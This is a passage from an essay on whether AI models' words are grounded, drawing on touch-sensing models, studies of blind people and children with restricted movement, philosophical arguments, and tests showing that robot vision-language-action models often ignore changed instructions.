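In *TacGen*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) go further and call touch a necessary dimension of physical representation. They trained simple predictors on vectors from photographs, with and without vectors from gel images. In one test on real objects, adding touch raised accuracy at classifying hardness from 80.2 to 90.1 per cent. When the task was to predict how heavy simulated objects were, adding touch raised R² from −0.36 to 0.21. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, so the predictions were poor even with touch.

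Another of their results counts against the word "necessary". Wang and colleagues trained a generator to produce a touch vector from a photograph. Adding these generated vectors raised R² by 0.589, and adding real ones raised it by 0.585. Because the generator receives only the photograph, its output can't contain facts about the object that the photograph lacks, but it can apply regularities learned from earlier pairs of pictures and touches, such as that shiny grey surfaces tend to be hard. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in a robot system, where touch during training improved the visual representation even when the robot later worked without touch.

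Touch can help a model in two ways. It can reveal the current state of the object in the hand, which no amount of earlier training can supply. It can also teach the model what an object's appearance usually indicates, and the model keeps that knowledge after the sensor is removed.

### Whether a touch recording is a different kind of link

A recorded touch with a label has much in common with a captioned photograph. A gel image is a photograph taken from inside the sensor. It reaches the model as an array of numbers, so Searle's complaint that cameras would supply "just more Chinese" also applies to it. Contrastive training rewards the model for matching a reading with the label that came with it, whether or not the label is true. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, touch worked best as a line of text, which counts against the idea that it needs a special kind of channel.

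Touch rules out some confusions between a thing and its picture or name. A framed photo of a dog and a sign with the word "dog" may both match CLIP's vector for "dog", but a fingertip would feel only glass on the photo and painted metal on the sign. Because a picture of fur can't produce the touch reading that fur does, a state that training selects for detecting fur by touch is more plausibly about fur than about images of fur.

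The advantage is limited, though, because good artificial fur could produce the same reading, and a fingertip-sized patch seldom shows whether the fur belongs to a dog or a rabbit. Touch is a better source than a photograph for some words and a worse one for others. The difference seems to lie in what the data can distinguish, and a theory that rules out reference in CLIP because of how it was trained would rule it out in UniTouch for the same reason. It may matter more that someone had to press or squeeze the object to get the reading, but the model did not do this itself.

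### Molyneux's question

Philosophers have long asked how sight and touch connect in people. In the late seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke to consider someone blind from birth who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If this person gained sight, could they tell which was which by looking, before touching either one?

The question resembles the one about matching structure between separately trained models. A cube's corners can be both felt and seen, so a newly sighted person might match the felt cube to the seen one without any examples. *Multisensory perception as an associative learning process* notes that if the link between the senses is instead a learned association, the answer is plainly no, since the person has had no chance to learn it.

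In 2011, Held and colleagues tested whether people who had been blind from birth could, once surgery gave them sight, connect what they saw with objects they knew by touch. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, the five patients, aged 8 to 17, could tell objects apart by sight but could not at first make this connection. Held and colleagues also reported that the patients developed the ability quickly once they had some visual experience.

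The philosopher John Schwenkler objects that the patients may not have seen the shapes properly. They matched one seen object with another, but *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains his worry that they could have done so using simpler features, such as the number of lines. *Multimodal theories of recognition and their relation to Molyneux's question* supports repeating the test with raised line drawings, which would not depend on seeing depth. Success would also be ambiguous, because a patient might count four corners by eye, remember feeling four corners, and work out the answer. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* argues that making the test visually easier also makes such reasoning easier.

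The experiment had only five patients and is open to these doubts, so it suggests that the answer is no but does not establish it. If the answer is no, people are like UniTouch in needing some paired experience before they can connect touch and vision. The patients' rapid later improvement suggests that people need far less of it than UniTouch does.

### Colour without sight

The best evidence of what someone can learn about a sense they lack comes from people blind from birth. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) cite several studies in which such people represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

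Knowing how colours relate is different from knowing which things have them. In 2019 Kim, Elli and Bedny asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed fairly well about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. This was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest of these to put into words, so blind people should have heard about it most. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer its rough shape and that it has feathers, but little about its colour.

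Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that the statistics of ordinary text contain a good deal of information about appearance, which blind people could absorb without deliberate inference. Work on language models makes this more plausible. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that models can reproduce people's associations between colours and adjectives from language alone. They also ask how far language and the senses can be separated if words already carry so much sensory information.

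On either account, people who lack sight know less than sighted people about which things have which colours, but the gap is much smaller for how colours relate to one another or to other ideas.

### Ratings of smell, sight and movement

Xu and colleagues looked for similar gaps in language models. They used people's existing ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover things like emotion and how easy something is to imagine. Six each cover a sense, for example how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five each cover moving a part of the body. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated the same words under much the same instructions.

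People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agree with each other. They counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that it did.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sense nor movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, were closer to people on scales related to vision. This fits the idea that each sense adds something of its own, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more ways than its training on images.

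Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that a model can close much of the gap without new sensory input. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some words and tested it on others. The match between how the model and people arranged the words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped very little, so part of what the model had learned was how to do the rating task.

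Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, the lowest of any scale, even though the model accepts images. Poor agreement with people's ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the sense in question. Good agreement is also weak evidence that it has the sense, because the scales measure how strongly people experience something, such as a rose, by smell. A model can learn this from other people's answers without knowing what roses smell like.

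Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, adapted a reading experiment to avoid using ratings. A person reads that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, then sees a picture of an eagle and says whether the sentence mentioned it. People answer faster if the eagle's wings are outstretched, though the sentence didn't mention them. Many psychologists take this as a sign that readers simulate the scene with their senses.

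Jones and colleagues tested whether ImageBind's vector for each sentence was closer to the picture or sound that fitted it.

| Implied feature | Example | Did ImageBind favour the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the sky or in its nest | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Yes |
| Orientation | A bat held high or swung | No |
| Apparent size | A bottle nearby or at the end of a counter | No |
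| Volume | A baby crying nearby or down the hall | No |

ImageBind could match pictures with explicit statements about orientation, such as that a nail was vertical. It failed when the orientation was only implied, because its text encoder did not infer from a sentence about hammering a nail into the floor that the nail was vertical. For volume, it failed even with explicit statements, although its training included sound. So adding a sense does not ensure that a model learns every feature the sense could supply. The loudness of a cry rarely helps to match a soundtrack with its video, so contrastive training does little to preserve it.

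Even for shape, ImageBind's scores did not account for the roughly 47 extra milliseconds people took when the picture did not fit.

Taken together, the ratings suggest that when a sense is missing, knowledge of the body movements involved in a concept suffers most, followed by knowledge of its sensory qualities. In blind people, knowledge of the colours of particular kinds of thing suffers. The touch experiments instead concern the state of one particular object. People who can't lift an opaque bottle don't know whether it is full either, but they still have the concept of fullness.

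### Harnad and Chalmers on the senses

Harnad thinks these partial successes of language depend on direct grounding through sensing and acting, and he calls the grounding that words get from definitions parasitic on it. He also thinks sensing differs from computing in a way that answers Searle. The person in the Chinese Room can carry out a chatbot's program by hand, but nobody could become a robot by carrying out its program, because a program doesn't include the robot's physical contact with things. By that argument, a file of recorded touch readings doesn't help, because the person in the room could process it like any other file.

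The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that all thought requires the senses. In the 2023 debate *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, he recalled a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers adds that the man could perhaps think about mathematics and logic, and form hypotheses about an outside world. If so, thought in general doesn't need the senses, though a system without them could only partly understand some things, such as redness or how to ride a bike.

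Chalmers also pointed out that models trained on text alone did about as well on many reasoning tests as models also trained on images. If the models were thinking, this is some evidence against the view that thought requires sensation.

The floating man is less helpful for words like "dog". Avicenna gives him a fully developed mind, so the story doesn't explain where his concepts came from. He may know that he exists, and perhaps that seven is prime, without being able to think about dogs in particular. Chalmers's case is therefore strongest for concepts that aren't about perceptible things, but Harnad is mainly concerned with words for perceptible things.

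The evidence from blind people doesn't settle the disagreement between Harnad and Chalmers. Someone who has never seen red has touched, heard and tasted many other things, and Harnad can say that their understanding of "red" rests on words grounded through those senses. A language model trained only on text would be a purer test, because it has no senses to draw on. But Harnad denies that such models understand anything, and Chalmers thinks that, past a certain point, the question of whether they "really" understand becomes a dispute about the word "understand".

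## Whether a model must act to ground its words

Harnad's standard for grounding requires a robot, and the limits of captions and recorded touch give some reason to agree with him. CLIP does not turn a camera, lift a cup or find out that it was wrong about the cup. But "interaction" can mean at least four things, and a system can do some of them without the others.

- *Choosing what to observe.* A program that requests one photograph after another from an archive does this, although it changes nothing in the scenes.
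- *Causing changes.* A timer that turns on a heater does this without observing anything.
- *Being corrected by the result.* Fine-tuning corrects a chatbot according to how people rate its answers.
- *Having a body.* A factory arm that repeats one fixed movement has a body and causes changes, but it doesn't choose what to observe or learn from mistakes.

### An argument that action is necessary

The case for action is easiest to assess as a series of premises.

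1. A word refers to a thing only if the learner can tell the thing from its appearances, such as pictures of it.
2. The difference between a thing and its appearances shows only when someone acts on the thing or moves around it.
3. A learner can use that difference only if it does the acting itself.
4. So a learner has to act to ground its words.

Premise 1 is too strong for some words, such as "Napoleon", because nobody today can walk around the man himself. But it may hold for the everyday words from which people learn the rest. Premise 2 is somewhat plausible. From one spot, a life-size photograph of a dog can look just like a dog, but someone who walks past will see either the dog's other side or the edge of a sheet of paper.

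The argument needs premise 3 because a film of that walk contains the same views. The psychologist Richard Held had a reason to think the film would not be enough. An animal that moves itself can relate the signals it sends to its muscles to the changes it then sees. If someone carries the animal along the same path, it gets the views without the signals, so it has less information for working out whether it moved or the world did.

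### Two kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on this question. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and its movements carried the other around, so both had much the same views. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow step under one side and an apparent drop under the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried ones showed no sign of doing so.

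A later experiment gave each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while the apparatus carried it. The kitten passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. The failures therefore didn't come from a general reluctance to move.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues suspected that carried kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars racing on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid more attention could tell the shallow side from the deep one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to could not. Attention might also explain the experiment with separate eyes, if a kitten took less interest in the room whenever the apparatus carried it.

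Held also found that people who looked through prisms that shifted their view learned to compensate when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. Several later studies found no such difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all.

The kittens that watched the cars couldn't walk, but they could turn their heads to follow something interesting. This research is therefore stronger evidence for the importance of choosing what to observe than for the importance of walking. It also concerns the use of sight to guide movement, and a kitten that steps out over a drop has failed at that, which is different from failing to understand a word.

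### Children with little control of movement

People who have had little control of their movements since birth offer a more direct test. Spinal muscular atrophy, a hereditary disease, destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Children with type 1, a severe form, never learn to sit without support unless treated with recent drugs, and many can hardly speak.

*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 22 untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11. To test whether a child understood a sentence, an examiner pointed to four pictures in turn, and the child signalled "yes" or "no", if necessary with the eyes or eyebrows. The 13 children who finished the test had a median score at the 50th percentile for their age. Children who could move less did not do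 significantly worse. One five-year-old scored 6 out of 64 for motor function and reached the 75th percentile for comprehension.

The study had no control group and left out children who had no way to signal "yes" and "no", so it may have missed some who understood little. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with the disease whose cognitive development was impaired. These records show that normal comprehension is possible with very little movement, but they don't establish how common it is.

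If meaning depends on moving about, children who can't move on their own should have particular trouble with words for spatial relations. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) describe 12 French-speaking children, aged two and three, with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a milder form of the disease than type 1. None had ever crawled, walked or driven a wheelchair. They understood spatial words as well as healthy children of the same age and were better at producing them, especially "in front of" and "behind". One proposed explanation is that a child who can't fetch a toy needs words to get an adult to fetch it. The paper also warns that these children's brains may develop differently, so their success may not show how other children learn.

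Hand use may matter more for language than crawling or walking. In *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026) studied 32 children with type 1 who had received the newer drugs. Hand skill correlated with language scores at 0.75, and adding a measure of general motor function did not improve the prediction. Handling objects may have helped the children learn words. But something else could affect both skills, and tests for small children often require them to move things, so hand skill may affect the scores directly.

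Restricted movement also seems to affect some words more than others. *Embodied language and early motor restriction* reviews research on children with nerve injuries to the arm from birth or with stiff, deformed joints. These children had more difficulty naming actions than other children, but their general vocabulary and grammar were not significantly different. Yet people whose limbs have been missing or paralysed since birth typically recognise other people's actions efficiently, according to *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. Performing an action probably enriches a person's understanding of the word for it, but people can evidently learn to recognise the action without performing it.

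This is good evidence against the idea that a learner must walk or handle things to understand most words, but much weaker evidence that a learner can do without other kinds of interaction. Fifteen of the 22 children in the study by Zappa and colleagues used powered wheelchairs, and all of them could answer questions and see how people responded. Their brains had also evolved in ancestors who moved. Nobody has tested a person who has never made a choice, changed anything or got a response.

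### A language model with a robot attached

Google's SayCan, from 2022, comes close to testing whether connecting a language model to a robot is enough to ground its words. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. A request for a drink might become "find a can", "pick up the can" and "bring it to the table". The robot's successes and failures never change the language model.

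SayCan acts on the world through a robot, but the results do not correct its language model. On a selection-based theory of reference, attaching the robot therefore does not change what the model's internal states refer to. Rhee's view that reference is a pattern of behaviour is more favourable to SayCan, because the whole system can fetch the can it talks about, but the pattern would belong to the robot and the language model together.

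### An agent that learns "dax"

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent that learns from the results of its actions in a simulated 3D world. When the agent comes across an unfamiliar object, it receives the sentence "This is a dax". After that single introduction, it can later carry out an instruction such as "Put the dax on the bed". The agent is trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward, in this case for carrying out the instruction.

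The quick learning depends on long training beforehand. An earlier agent, described in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), needed thousands of training episodes before it showed any knowledge of words. Much of that time went into learning to see and move. An agent that already knew "ball" and "tv" learned further words faster than one that started from nothing, and the pace seemed to increase as its vocabulary grew.

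The "dax" agent has three of the four kinds of interaction, plus a simulated body. It moves objects, and its reward depends on where they end up. Hill and colleagues also found a way to encourage it to seek the names of objects that might be useful later, so it can choose what to learn.

On a selection-based theory, this agent is a much better case for reference than CLIP. A state that responded equally to the dax and to a picture of one on the wall would sometimes lead the agent to the wrong place, and it would miss the reward. However, the agent learns "dax" by storing it in memory during the episode, after the training that shaped its network. Training selected a general ability to link new names to objects, so on this theory "dax" refers only if it inherits its function from that ability. This seems reasonable, since people also learn names that neither evolution nor earlier practice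 specifically prepared them for.

A dax on a simulated bed is also only data in a computer, so if the word "dax" refers to anything, it refers to a simulated object. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this kind of training can ground words, but it does not show that the training grounds them in physical things.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements. Models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start from networks already trained on text, or on text and images, and are then trained to control robots. Unlike the training in SayCan, this training changes the part of the model that processes language. More recent vision-language-action models include Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series.

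Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model in that series. It starts from Gemma 3, a model with about four billion adjustable numbers that accepts images and text, and adds a smaller network, the "action expert", with 860 million. Each training example contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, a prompt and the movements that followed in a recording. Training makes those recorded movements more probable:

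$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here *a* stands for a short run of movements, *o* for the recent observations and *C* for the prompt, which includes the instruction.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set it out for two similar models. Training mixes the recorded movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$, and the network has to output the difference between them:

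$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \text{target} = x_1 - x_0$$

Suppose the recorded movement of one joint is 0.6 and the noise is −0.2. Halfway between them, the network receives 0.2 and should output 0.8, which is the movement minus the noise. The trained model starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction the model predicts until the result is a movement.

Errors made by π0.7's action expert do not alter the larger network. Engineers instead train the larger network to predict the same movements as a series of discrete codes, so its states also have to carry information useful for movement.

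This is still mostly imitation. The formula measures how closely π0.7 matches the recorded movement and doesn't depend on whether the cup ended up in the sink, much as CLIP's loss doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. Success affects the training through the choice of recordings and their labels. Robot datasets usually consist of good demonstrations by people. Ai and colleagues also include failures and recordings of robots trained by reinforcement learning, and they label the quality of each attempt and any mistakes. At run time, the prompt can then specify a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

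π0.7 can follow varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It folded a T-shirt using a robot that had no training in laundry, about as well as expert human operators did when they first tried to control that robot. With step-by-step spoken guidance, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. These abilities go well beyond repeating a memorised movement, but a robot can do a task well without using the words that describe it.

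### When the robot ignores the words

Suppose in every training recording with a can of soup on the table, someone picks up the soup. A robot could learn to fetch the soup whenever it sees that table, whatever the instruction. Researchers can detect this by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first removed the instructions from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. Its "Goal" tasks all take place in the same scene, so only the instruction specifies what to do.

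| Success rate | All tasks, with instruction | All tasks, without | Goal tasks, with instruction | Goal tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

Two of the models complete more than half of all the tasks without any instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports a smaller gap on another set of 24 tasks, where a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time and one trained with them 47.8 per cent. But the Goal results show that these models can use words, since they learned to follow the instruction in choosing a task when training put several tasks in one scene.

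The models do much worse when asked to do something nobody demonstrated in that scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and the models still tended to go for the soup. Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions for 50 such tasks. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of attempts and completed the requested task in 13.2 per cent, but carried out the old task in 60.9 per cent.

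Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same behavior in physical robots. They asked the robot for a different object that it could see and reach, and recorded which object it moved toward.

| Model and setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
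| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In simulation, all of these objects had also appeared in the training data as something to pick up. Two models that learn to predict both future video and movements reached for the requested object in less than 2 per cent of attempts, so learning how scenes change did not solve the problem.

Language does generally affect what the models do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent on tasks that differ mainly in the object, and from 98.0 to 11.7 per cent on the Goal tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) gives an exception, in which a robot makes nearly the same movement when the instruction is "xxx".

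Linear probes could also identify the newly requested object from the models' internal states with high accuracy, but this information rarely determined what the robot picked up. This resembles CLIP's trouble matching colours to objects.

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the point at which words affect movement. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on an altered instruction, restored the original internal values at one layer, and measured how the predicted movement changed. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to swapped directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted much less when "apple" became "fruit" or when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene. A model that understood the request should ignore some rewordings, but it should react more to a missing object. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that the method tests whether words influence the movement, not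 whether the model interprets them correctly.

Fang and colleagues could strengthen that influence without retraining the model. They calculate one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with one, setting ω to 3 moves it 2 cm to the right. When a separately trained model predicted the movement without words, this method raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8 to 46.3 per cent. Taking the familiar object out of the scene also helped, raising π0.5's success in one group of tasks from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The models could therefore often connect the words with the right object, but a habit tied to the scene was stronger.

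None of these tests included π0.7, whose success in unfamiliar kitchens is hard to explain as a habit tied to one scene. The failures probably come more from the data than from this type of model. Where the scene already determines the task, a model can imitate the correct action without using the instruction, just as CLIP can usually match images to captions in random batches without using "under". Training on action therefore grounds a word only if the correct action depends on that word.

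### Things and their appearances

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that referential grounding doesn't require embodiment, because they think fine-tuned chatbots can have it without a body. They also hold that embodiment isn't sufficient, because connecting a language model to a robot, as SayCan does, doesn't by itself ground the model's words. But they allow that training on physical tasks can strengthen grounding, because success then depends on the state of the world. In their 2026 blog post, they describe models such as Gemini Robotics and the π series as the most interesting new cases. They argue that training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

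The tests with changed instructions suggest that this is more plausible for some states than for others. To grasp a can, a robot needs information about where the can is, so training should tend to preserve a state that carries it. If the scene already determines which can to grasp, the word "soup" may contribute very little. A robot could then have states about the can in front of it even though its training did almost nothing to connect the word with cans.

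In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that success in guiding behaviour is too easy to achieve. People also tune the simple controllers that keep a machine at a set speed or temperature, because the controllers' internal states guide the machine successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents temperature in a very basic way. But the example makes their standard look modest, and a robot that met it would still be far from understanding what it is told.

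Those who think grounding requires action can reply that fine-tuning a chatbot only improves its descriptions, and that a description fits a good enough imitation as well as the real thing. A photograph of a cup may match the caption "a cup" very well, but an attempt to pick up the photographed cup will fail. On this view, recordings only capture how things appear, however many there are, and only action can distinguish things from their appearances.

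This is a good reason to value the results of actions, but it doesn't establish premise 3. Robot recordings can include motor commands as well as camera images, and those commands supply the information that Held thought a carried animal lacked. The recordings can also include failed grasps, so a model that learns from a robot's failure to lift a photograph has evidence about the difference between cups and pictures, although the model itself never moved.

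Acting doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the difference either. In another example from *LIBERO-PRO*, the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. The result should have corrected it, but nothing in its training had taught it to check. The "dax" agent does act successfully, but every object in its world is simulated, so its success can't distinguish a physical thing from an imitation that responds in the same way.

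A robot has one advantage over a model that learns only from records. If old recordings don't settle whether a cup is real, the robot can reach for it to find out. This helps the robot know what is in front of it. A person looking through a shop window can't reach for the cup on display, but still refers to cups when wondering whether it is a picture.
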